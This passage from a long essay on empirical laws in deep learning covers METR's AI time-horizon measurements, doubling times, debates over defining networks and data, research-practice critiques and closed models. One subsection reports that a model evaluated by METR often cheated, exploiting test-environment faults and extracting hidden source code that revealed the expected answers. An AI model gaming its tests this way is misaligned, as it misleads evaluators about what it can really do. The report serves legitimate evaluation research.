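A computer searches for the h and β that make these 40 results most probable, and finds h = 64 minutes and β ≈ 1 (with natural logarithms). When β is 1, the odds of success are h divided by t, so at 256 minutes they are 64 to 256, or one success for every four failures.

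The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. In the example, it crosses 80% at about 16 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The example's 99% horizon would be about 40 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

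The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only a task's length therefore can't tell whether trying again would help.

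### Two doubling times

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the horizon grew exponentially. It doubled every 207 days (95 per cent confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the tasks and on the first year included.

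| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The 196 days for the enlarged set rely on the original measurements for the oldest models.)

A doubling time of 207 days means growth of about 3.4 times a year, so the choice of period can change the growth rate by a factor of five. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January results. Reaching a month of human work, which Kwa and colleagues set at 167 hours, would take five more doublings, or 2.8 years at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

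The estimated doubling time gets shorter with each later starting year, whereas it would hardly change if horizons grew at one fixed rate. Either growth sped up around 2024, or the recent models are too few to show the long-run rate. A fixed-rate exponential curve underestimated growth in its first real test on new data, which favours the first explanation. A doubling time of 207 days predicts that horizons would grow by a factor of 2.5 in the nine months after the first results came out, but according to a note by one of the main authors, they grew about sixfold.

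Part of the difference comes from the tasks. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days on the old set to 89 on the new one, although most of the models were the same. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no strict criteria for choosing them.

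The January figures also contain an error. In March, METR found that its fitting program had made every curve slightly too shallow, and the correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. That is about a third of a doubling, so it barely affects the trend.

### Running out of long tasks

A horizon is reliable only if the set contains both shorter and longer tasks. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. As a result, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. By February, METR (2026) considered the enlarged set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it. METR warns on its tracking page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

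Near this ceiling, the choice of method starts to matter. In March, METR (2026) analysed Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon dropped to nine hours, even though the results were strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

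Leaving out METR's published tasks reduced the same model's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of long public tasks. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

The task lengths are also uncertain. In the same analysis, 80 per cent of individual human times were within about a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be the ones METR overestimated most, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30 per cent, but the analyst couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

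These problems also make the curve hard to explain. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether success falls exponentially with task length, with a constant half-life. This would happen if a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute that the task would take a human. A model with a 50% chance of success at one hour would then have a 25% chance at two hours, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The reported ratio is between a sixth and a quarter, which is evidence against a half-life. But that ratio depends on the logistic curve, and in METR's comparison, a more flexible curve that includes the half-life as a special case predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve.

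### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the enlarged set and got three very different horizons. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

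| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three treatments can distort the estimate. Counting every attempt that involved cheating as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that determine the result. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than a year of growth at a doubling time of 89 days. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend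 to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

This is more serious than the usual problem of scoring rules, because it is unclear whether the model did the task at all. Partial credit or a different threshold only changes how a test counts an answer.

### Tasks outside the set

METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, extending its measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring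 philosophical arguments.

Earlier results were consistent with this. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear success criteria or a situation that changes while the model works. With each additional point, the average success rate fell about 8 percentage points further below what the task's length predicted. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9. However, performance improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, so messiness seemed to lower success rates without slowing their improvement.

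In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes that the trend holds for real work. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than extrapolations of METR's chart, and that the gap is widening. At 80 per cent success, he writes, the horizon of OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations imply. This comparison is evidence against applying METR's trend to research work in general, but it covers only a few months and uses different tasks from METR's, so it doesn't refute the trend METR measured. METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

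### Hours and index points

Even within METR's own tasks, an extra hour or a doubling of task length may not always add the same amount of difficulty. The standard fit assumes that difficulty for a model rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates the shape of the relation from the data. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, it finds that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new fit also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard fit on all twelve measures used.

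A possible reason is that some of the measured time has little to do with how hard the task is. In Kwa and colleagues' recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks even where the hours on its axis are misleading. The relation between time and difficulty may not stay the same for tasks that take weeks.

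The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, does not use human task times. It uses the same family of statistical methods to estimate the abilities of models and the difficulties of tests together, from results on many benchmarks. Because nobody has to time people on the tests, it can draw on a much wider range of evidence. But its points have no everyday unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would doubling the whole scale. A reader therefore needs to know other models on the scale to understand what a model can do after gaining ten points.

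The index can still show whether progress is speeding up, since stretching the scale changes the old and new rates equally. METR used it this way in an investigation of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This comparison still assumes that a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down, an assumption that failed for doublings of the time horizon.

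### A law about an industry

A more basic objection to treating any of these trends as a law of machine learning is that they depend on release date, which is not a property of a network. The number of parameters is such a property, just as pressure and volume are properties of a gas. A small network trained today will not have a time horizon of many hours just because the year is 2026. If every laboratory stopped training new models, the trend would end without any change in how networks behave. On this view, the doubling time describes how an industry spends money and finds better methods.

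The objection applies to the trend but not to the time horizon itself. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, calculating a horizon does not involve release dates. It uses only the model's results and the human times, so the horizon describes a particular model with particular tools on particular tasks.

A regularity in an industry can also be worth knowing. Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, helped people plan even though no property of silicon fixed the rate. A trend over time can likewise help governments decide when to prepare for more capable AI, whereas a law stated in training compute gives them dates only if they can forecast spending. But a horizon can't be counted directly, as transistors can. It is a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of tasks and curve. METR's data also go back only to 2019, compared with decades for Moore's law,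 and the trend has already changed pace.

One could try to turn the trend into a law about systems by replacing the date with the causes of the growth. Kwa and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models doubled every 6 to 10 months. If compute were the only cause, the horizon's doubling time of 207 days would mean that the horizon is proportional to compute raised to a power between about 0.9 and 1.5. Researchers could test such a relation by training models of different sizes in the same year. But training methods also improved while compute grew, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to carry out long sequences of actions may explain the horizon's faster growth since 2024. They don't know whether that gain will continue or happened only once.

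METR's investigation of Anthropic gives more direct evidence that compute isn't enough. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though METR calls this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

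If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, the growth rate depends partly on the horizon already reached. Growth would then be faster than exponential, and a doubling time measured in one period would be too long for the next. Limits on compute, or an agreement among laboratories to slow down, would lengthen the doubling time. Extrapolating the trend therefore means assuming that these influences will balance as they did in the years used for the fit.

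## Missing definitions of networks and data

A time horizon describes one model on one set of tasks. Most of the other candidate laws are supposed to hold for deep neural networks in general, but nobody has defined exactly what a deep network is. Preetum Nakkiran raised this problem in his Harvard thesis, *Towards an Empirical Theory of Deep Learning* (2021), and summarized it two years later in the survey by Goldblum and colleagues. He argues that there are two obvious definitions, one far too broad and the other far too narrow.

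### Too many networks or too few

The broad definition allows any architecture, meaning any way of wiring simple units together. A single unit can act as a logic gate. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Computers are built from logic gates, so a large enough network can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Abbe and Sandon (2018) recall that networks of polynomial size can express any function that a program can compute in polynomial time. Polynomial here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

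Some of these functions are learning methods, which take a list of labelled examples and a new case and return a prediction. If any wiring counts as a deep network, a law of deep networks must also hold for all these methods, and the theory of deep learning becomes a theory of everything that computers can learn. Such a theory would explain little about the networks people actually use.

One could narrow the definition by requiring the network to learn by gradient descent, which would exclude some problems. Suppose each example is a string of 30 binary digits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd. Such rules, called parities, are easy for a network to represent, and another program can find the right one quickly by solving simple equations. But Abbe and Sandon prove that certain deep learning algorithms fail to learn parities. There are about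 a billion possible rules for 30 digits, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all strings, so knowing how well one rule fits reveals almost nothing about the others.

The restriction still allows networks that nobody would build. For example, someone could fix nearly all the layers to run some other learning program, and use gradient descent to adjust only a handful of weights.

The narrow definition is a list of the architectures in use, such as residual networks and transformers. Nakkiran objects that this would give only a "theory of ResNets" or a "theory of Transformers". Lists also go out of date. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2022), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, note that convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over a picture, dominated computer vision from about 1998 to 2020. Then transformers, which came from language processing, took over.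 A list of vision architectures from 2019 could easily have left out transformers, and it would have given no reason to expect that a law for the older architectures would hold for them.

Nakkiran wants a definition of "reasonable architectures" that includes everything successful today and everything that could succeed later, but nobody has one. Defining them as the architectures that work doesn't help, because any network that failed would be excluded, and "reasonable networks generalize well" would be true by definition.

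The list may matter less than it seems if architectures are roughly interchangeable. In the same survey, Zachary Lipton suspects that people have overstated the role of architectures, and that an equally massive effort might have achieved similar results with something closer to the older recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on images when researchers match their compute, data and training methods. Image generators with different architectures even produce nearly identical pictures if they start from the same random noise. Perhaps all these networks tend toward certain kinds of solutions, and this shared tendency could replace the list if someone learned to measure it. However, people kept these architectures because they worked, so selection may explain some of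 the resemblance.

### Why a law has to assume something about data

A law about performance on new examples also needs a definition of the data. Suppose cards 1 to 6 each have a red or a blue back. A learner sees that cards 1 to 4 are red, blue, red and blue, and has to guess the colours of cards 5 and 6. One learner continues the pattern and guesses red, then blue. Another reverses it and guesses blue, then red. The table gives each learner's correct guesses for every possible pair of colours.

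| Cards 5 and 6 | Learner that continues the pattern | Learner that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 1 | 1 |
| Red, blue | 2 | 0 |
| Blue, red | 0 | 2 |
| Blue, blue | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four pairs are equally likely, both learners average one correct guess out of two, the same as tossing a coin. They would still get half right on average with any other strategy or more cards. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, which Simon and colleagues credit to Wolpert (1996). No learner can generalize on completely arbitrary data. For example, the networks that memorized random labels for photographs did no better than guessing on new photographs.

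A larger set of randomly labelled photographs would not have helped those networks either, so the exponent in a scaling law for their test error would be zero. Every law about test error therefore assumes something about the data, even if no symbol in the equation stands for it. In the scaling formula, the assumption is implicit in the constants, which researchers fit to one particular collection of text.

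The theorem is less bleak than it sounds because nearly all the labelings it averages over have no pattern. There are 2^100 ways to give 100 examples one of two labels, and programs of 50 bits or fewer can generate less than one in 500 trillion of them. If real data come mostly from that tiny fraction, one learner can do well on many kinds of data. In the survey, Andrew Gordon Wilson gives the example of transformers, which solve problems in a wide range of fields despite what people often take the theorem to imply. But the theorem doesn't identify what real data have in common.

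Laws about training alone don't have this problem. The edge of stability concerns how the parameters move, and neural collapse concerns how the network arranges examples it has already fitted. Neither requires the labels to follow a pattern that extends to new examples.

### What natural data have in common

Nakkiran's argument also applies to data. A law for all possible data conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem, while a law for a list of datasets covers only those datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and a few collections of web text. If we define "natural" data as whatever networks learn well, the law is circular again.

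Simon and colleagues list several statistical regularities that could provide a better definition. Images and sounds can be broken down into waves, which in a photograph range from the broad change between sky and ground to the fine texture of grass. In many kinds of images and sounds, the strength of these waves falls as a power of their frequency. Images and sounds are also sparse, meaning that a few wavelets, which are short ripples of different sizes, can reproduce most of an image or sound. Text follows Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Text and images are also hierarchical, with letters inside words inside sentences, or eyes inside faces.

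The first three are easy to measure and understand, but they are too weak to define learnable data. If you shuffle all the words in a library, Zipf's law holds just as well, yet a language model could learn nothing from the result except how common each word is. Shifting every wave in a photograph sideways by a random amount leaves the strength of the waves unchanged but destroys the picture. Either change would remove the hierarchy, so hierarchy is a better candidate, but it is harder to measure because people can divide a sentence or a scene into parts in more than one way.

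Simon and colleagues suggest that models may often learn from a small set of sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that contain everything relevant. For someone estimating the bias of a coin, the numbers of heads and tails are sufficient because the order of the tosses is irrelevant. Nobody knows which statistics are sufficient for a collection of photographs, or whether they are the same for every model and stage of training.

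If researchers found such statistics, they could put them into the laws. One explanation of the scaling exponents already depends on the number of dimensions in which the data vary, and another on how quickly skills become rarer. But researchers don't have a way to measure these numbers without training a network first. If they did, they could predict the exponent for a new dataset and then check the prediction.

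Some researchers conclude that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both, and the parity example supports them. Few datasets have a simpler rule than parity, but some networks can't learn it, so describing the data is not enough to predict what a network will do.

Even the phrase "the data" is becoming less clear. Lipton notes that developers now combine specialized labelled examples, human feedback and components trained on web-scale text, with different objectives for different parts. A law relating performance to the number of training examples would have to specify which of these examples count.

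### The part that older theory left out

People who complain that deep learning lacks a theory often compare it with older methods, such as linear models and kernel methods (which predict by comparing a new example with the training examples using a chosen similarity formula). Lipton thinks this comparison is deeply misleading. In complex fields, those methods worked only after people put extraordinary effort into choosing how to describe the data, and no satisfying theory explained their choices.

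Suppose a program has to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. A linear classifier fails if its inputs are the coordinates x and y, because no straight line separates the two groups. If someone supplies x² + y² as an input, a single threshold is enough. The theory of linear classifiers explains well how the program works once it has that input, but not how anyone thought of x² + y². The choice is obvious for a circle, but specialists took years to find useful descriptions for recognizing a frog. Lipton recalls a saying among practitioners that one great hand-made feature mattered far more than any difference between algorithms.

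A deep network learns its description of the data and its classifier together. According to Lipton, what makes a description suitable has always been an open question, and deep learning has only shifted the choice of description from the people who prepared the data to the algorithm. This weakens Wilson's claim that old theorems already cover the supposed mysteries of deep learning. The theorems may apply to networks, but they never explained what makes a description suitable.

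Lipton adds, more hopefully, that a useful theory can treat the network as a black box. Suppose a network flags 90 per cent of patients who have a disease and 10 per cent of those who don't. In a new hospital it flags 26 per cent of all patients. If the hospitals differ only in the share of patients who have the disease, the new hospital's share p must satisfy 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p is 20 per cent. This calculation needs no definition of a deep network, but it does depend on that assumption about the data.

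### Does complexity rule out simple laws?

Even with perfect definitions, training might be too complicated to follow simple laws. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish between not understanding why a trained network gives a particular answer and not understanding how training produced that network. They call the second learning opacity and attribute it to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

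One is sensitivity to the starting point. Their example is a simple population model in which each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51, the value after ten steps is 0.530, but starting from 0.52 it is 0.996. For networks, they point to the distribution from which the experimenter draws the random starting weights. In one experiment, changing only the parameters of this distribution changed the test error by up to about 12 percentage points. In another, the distribution determined whether training converged at all.

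Training also involves feedback. Each weight's next step depends on the gradient, which depends on all the other weights, and the step then changes the gradient. Stein and Raidl think this may be why nobody has found a useful formula for the path of individual weights in a realistic network, and why researchers have to rely on experiments.

The last property is sensitivity to context, which for a network means the training data and their order. Researchers trained one network to classify squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes, and its accuracy depended on when they switched. In another case, an invisible change to one training image reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Removing any of these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

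This is convincing for individual weights, but it doesn't carry over to aggregates, as Stein and Raidl's own population model shows. Someone who knows the starting value to two decimal places can't predict the value after a hundred steps. But for almost every starting value, the long-run average is 0.5, and the population spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1. Stein and Raidl accept that aggregates can behave this way. They mention that simple equations describe populations of predators and prey even though nobody can follow every animal, and they call the search for the right level of detail a promising route. Similarly, two short equations already approximate how the swings and the excess sharpness rise and fall at the edge of stability in network training, without following every weight.

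The results on starting weights are harder to dismiss because test error is itself an aggregate. However, the experimenter chooses the distribution of the starting weights and can report it. Boyle's law also fails if the temperature changes, and the remedy is to hold the temperature constant or add it to the equation. A law of test error would have a serious problem if two runs that differed only in their random draws regularly ended 12 points apart, but the 12-point gap comes from comparing different settings. The 16 predictions reversed by the altered training image don't show whether the error over a whole test set changed.

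Stein and Raidl leave open whether sensitivity to data also prevents general explanations of training. They know of no study that checks whether an explanation still holds when the data or their order changes. There is some evidence about how laws, as opposed to explanations, depend on the data. Hestness and colleagues found power laws for text, speech and photographs that had the same form but different exponents.

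### How exact a definition has to be

Nakkiran presents the missing definitions as obstacles to a formal, unified theory, but he doesn't conclude that a science of deep learning is impossible. In the same answer in Goldblum and colleagues' survey, he argues that researchers already understand a good deal. If they understood nothing, he writes, they would have no idea how a model would behave after they added a single parameter. He compares this partial understanding to the theory of evolution and the germ theory of disease, neither of which is formal or provable. Biologists have been able to explain how species arise even though they still disagree about how to define a species.

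This reply works only for some laws. Boyle could not have said exactly which substances were gases, or what a gas was made of, but he could measure the pressure and volume of the air in his tube. His vague notion of "gas" left it unclear exactly which substances the law covered, but he could not have stated the law at all if his notion of "pressure" had been as vague.

By this standard, the edge of stability is safe, because the learning rate and the sharpness have exact definitions even if "deep network" does not. Scaling laws are fairly safe too, because the two groups that counted parameters differently stated their procedures, so others could reconcile their results. A law about how many features a network learns would not be safe, because researchers don't agree on what counts as a feature.

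The reply also fails to protect sweeping claims. Anyone can dismiss a counterexample to "larger networks generalize better on natural data" by calling the network unreasonable or the data unnatural. However, no one can begin to prove a theorem about natural images without first defining what a natural image is.

Scientists eventually replaced the list of gases that obey Boyle's law with a condition, low density, that anyone can check for an untested gas. The edge of stability has a similar condition, because a given network will reach it when the learning rate exceeds a minimum that experimenters can measure. Scaling laws have no such condition yet. To find out whether a new architecture follows a scaling law, a laboratory has to train it at several sizes and see whether the losses fit the curve.

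## How research practice gets in the way

To test a law, researchers must run controlled experiments, changing one thing at a time and reporting what happened. Neural networks suit such experiments well, but much of the field's effort goes into beating the best previous score, and companies keep outside researchers from studying many of the strongest models.

### The alchemy dispute

Researchers have long called for better experiments. In the editorial *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) argued that most learning algorithms were too complex for formal analysis, so researchers should experiment and look for empirical laws that would help them build theories. He suggested removing one component of a program to see what it contributed, and generating artificial data with a known amount of noise. He also wanted scores compared with what a trivial program would achieve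 and with the best possible result. If 90 per cent of cases belong to one category, a program that always names that category is right 90 per cent of the time, so 91 per cent is not impressive. If 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, 69 per cent is close to the best possible result.

Almost all neural network experiments now need repeated runs or statistical tests, because training starts from random parameters and usually takes the examples in random order. Langley thought researchers would rarely need either, since they control both the program and the data, though he made an exception for effects such as the order of the examples.

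In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (2006), Drummond concluded that researchers had ignored most of the editorial. They had taken up testing, but usually only ran two algorithms on some standard datasets and applied a significance test to the difference. Such a test helps to rule out chance, but a significant difference can be too small to matter. With ten million test examples, for instance, an error rate of 13.9 per cent is significantly better than 14.0 per cent. Drummond preferred confidence intervals, which show how large the gain is, and more exploration of where and why an algorithm works.

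The best-known complaint came from Ali Rahimi in December 2017, when he accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. He said that machine learning had become "alchemy", a collection of tricks that work well but that nobody really understands. François Chollet of Google agreed, and Matthew Hutson's news report *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018) quotes him describing researchers as relying on "folklore and magic spells". The essay *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares machine learning to cryptography before Shannon, Diffie and Hellman, which suggests that a field can outgrow this state.

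Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called the charge insulting and wrong. He wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have nearly always come before their theories, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years because no theory guaranteed that training would succeed, even though the networks worked in practice.

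The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Rahimi accepted in *Response to Yann LeCun* that alchemy speeds up progress, and said that more mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn what experts know by intuition. He and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they used "rigor" mainly to mean better experiments.

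LeCun's history is no argument against that. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan, et al., 2026) points out that the Wright brothers built their airplane before there was a full theory of flight, but only after controlled experiments in which they measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiled detailed tables.

Rahimi and Recht's addendum contains a small example of what they were asking for. In their talk, they had described an unexplained failure in a network after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague traced the failure to a bug involving Adam, the adaptive training method. One of Adam's settings is normally 0.999, and the new rounding turned it into 1. Adam divides by 1 minus a power of this setting, so it was dividing by zero. The bug did not explain other examples from the talk, including cases where adding the same numbers in a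 different order led gradient descent to a very different solution.

They also noted that engineers adjust architectures until the standard training methods can fit them, so popular networks have passed a kind of selection. Any law based on these networks, even one that holds for all of them, may hold only for networks that suit gradient descent.

The following year, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized how researchers write papers, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). One complaint was that researchers credit a new design with gains that come from adjusting hyperparameters. They suspected that the field had grown too quickly for its small pool of experienced reviewers, and that researchers had reasons to put citations, attention and business opportunities ahead of scholarship. Their immediate remedy was for researchers to stop each bad habit, which is hard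 for one researcher to do alone if the habit helps people get published.

Some things have improved since then. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) still describes the field as partly alchemical, but he names two kinds of theory that make useful predictions well outside the systems people have already tested. These are scaling laws and the theory of extremely wide networks, which engineers can use to predict how the best learning rate changes with a model's size. The edge-of-stability experiments also match Rahimi's request closely because they used small networks and varied the learning rate in a controlled way. But Nguyen thinks most successful results still come from trying things out rather than from confirming a prediction. Researchers also have to find most hyperparameters by search.

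### What closed models prevent

Even careful experimenters need access to the models they study, but the companies behind the best-known language models publish little about them, partly to protect their lead over competitors. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines which conclusions researchers can draw with different degrees of access. Users of a closed model enter text and get text back, whereas anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run the network.

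Without the weights, researchers often can't tell whether a model assigns a higher probability to one continuation than to another. If a camper without a pillow stuffs an old sweater, "leaves" would be an unusual but sensible filling, and "water" would be impossible. To test whether a model has learned this difference, researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the two words. A closed model outputs only one word, which may be neither of them. Researchers could ask it which word makes more sense, but answering questions about sentences is a different task, and large, heavily fine-tuned models have an advantage at it. The Brier score, which removed some of the apparent jumps in ability, also requires these probabilities.

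A high test score alone doesn't establish that a model can solve new problems of the same kind, because the model may have seen the answers during training. To check for this, researchers have to search the training text for the test questions, which they can't do with only the weights.

Without the training history, researchers can't show that one change inside a network led to another. Biderman and colleagues describe language models that suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax and afterwards get much better at grammar. The finished model has both the representation and the ability, so researchers can only tell which came first from copies saved during training (called checkpoints).

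Closed models can make it difficult even to repeat a measurement. Michaelov and colleagues report that the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognizing prime numbers varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison now, because neither version is still available.

A closed product may also contain hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools alongside its language model. In one experiment, a system with a calculator did better at arithmetic than its language model did alone. If a chatbot's arithmetic scores jump from one version to the next, the jump might look like an emergent ability, but outsiders can't tell whether the network changed or the company added a tool.

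The best evidence for scaling laws is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, but other laboratories can't repeat it because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its training compute.

Closed models are good enough for some purposes. A single success shows that a system can do a task, and a mathematical proof is valid whatever produced it, if people can check it. For most other research, Michaelov and colleagues recommend open-weight models, preferably ones such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers also release the training data, code and checkpoints. Researchers who use a closed model should explain why and record its version and the date. Reviewers should be ready to reject papers that don't deal with the problem. Companies could help by letting users choose an exact version and keeping old ones available for a reasonable period, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that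 guarantees this.

The strongest models are often closed. Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported scores alone don't justify choosing a closed model, since outsiders can't compare such models reliably. This is a good argument for someone choosing a model to study, but it doesn't solve the problem for laws. If researchers can test a law only on open models, its range of validity ends with the largest of them, and people most want forecasts for larger models.

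### Watching a network train

Access to checkpoints matters even more if Biderman and colleagues are right about what a science of AI should study. Their title uses a film-making phrase for leaving mistakes to be corrected after shooting, and they think AI developers work the same way. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the bias inside the network remained.

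Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should instead find out why training produces a behaviour. Progress would mean predicting a property before training ends, then adjusting training while it is under way, and eventually designing training to produce the property reliably. Researchers can already use scaling laws to predict loss.

Their strongest example concerns units in image classifiers that respond to only one class, such as dogs. These units are easy to name, so researchers hoped to use them to explain how networks recognize things. Later experiments showed that such units harm performance. Researchers who followed the training process then explained the units as leftovers from an early stage of training. Someone who studied only the finished network could have accurately described what each unit responds to and still been wrong about its importance.

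Researchers can also intervene during training. In the case of syntax and grammar, they changed when the internal representation appeared and confirmed that it helped cause the later improvement. This is much better evidence of a cause than the order of events alone.

Comparing several training runs also helps to find the right level of description. In one set of language models, the mechanisms stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes, while the units involved changed considerably. Similarly, the networks that learned modular addition all used circles, but with different frequencies. A statement about a mechanism might therefore become a law, but a statement about unit 347 in layer 8 is unlikely to.

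Their example of research on memorization is more ambiguous. The developers of the Pythia models predicted that a network would be more likely to memorize text it saw late in training. Their first experiments found that the order made no difference, but two later studies with better methods supported the prediction. Biderman and colleagues present this as good scientific practice, because the researchers stated their hypothesis in advance and didn't give up after one negative result. But if people improve their methods only when they dislike the result, they will tend to confirm whatever they expected. Having two supporting studies makes this case more convincing.

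One of the paper's open problems would be an ideal subject for a human-interpretable law. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in a given profession as often as women really work in it. The share of women in the training pictures and the share in the generated ones are both easy to measure and understand. But setting the training share to the real-world share doesn't produce that share in the generated pictures, and nobody has a formula for the training share that would.

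Some laws can be established without knowing a network's training history. Boyle didn't need to know how the air had got into his tube, and neural collapse describes the arrangement that a network approaches, whatever path its training takes. The argument for studying training history is strongest for claims about causes and mechanisms, where two networks with the same loss can work differently. But researchers then have to save many checkpoints or train many networks, which few can afford to do with large ones.

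### Unequal tuning and lucky runs

Training many networks is no help if the comparison between them is unfair. Papers often compare a new method with an older one, called the baseline. Suppose both methods have a default learning rate of 0.001 and reach these accuracies:

| Learning rate | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| 0.01 | 91.2% | 91.8% |
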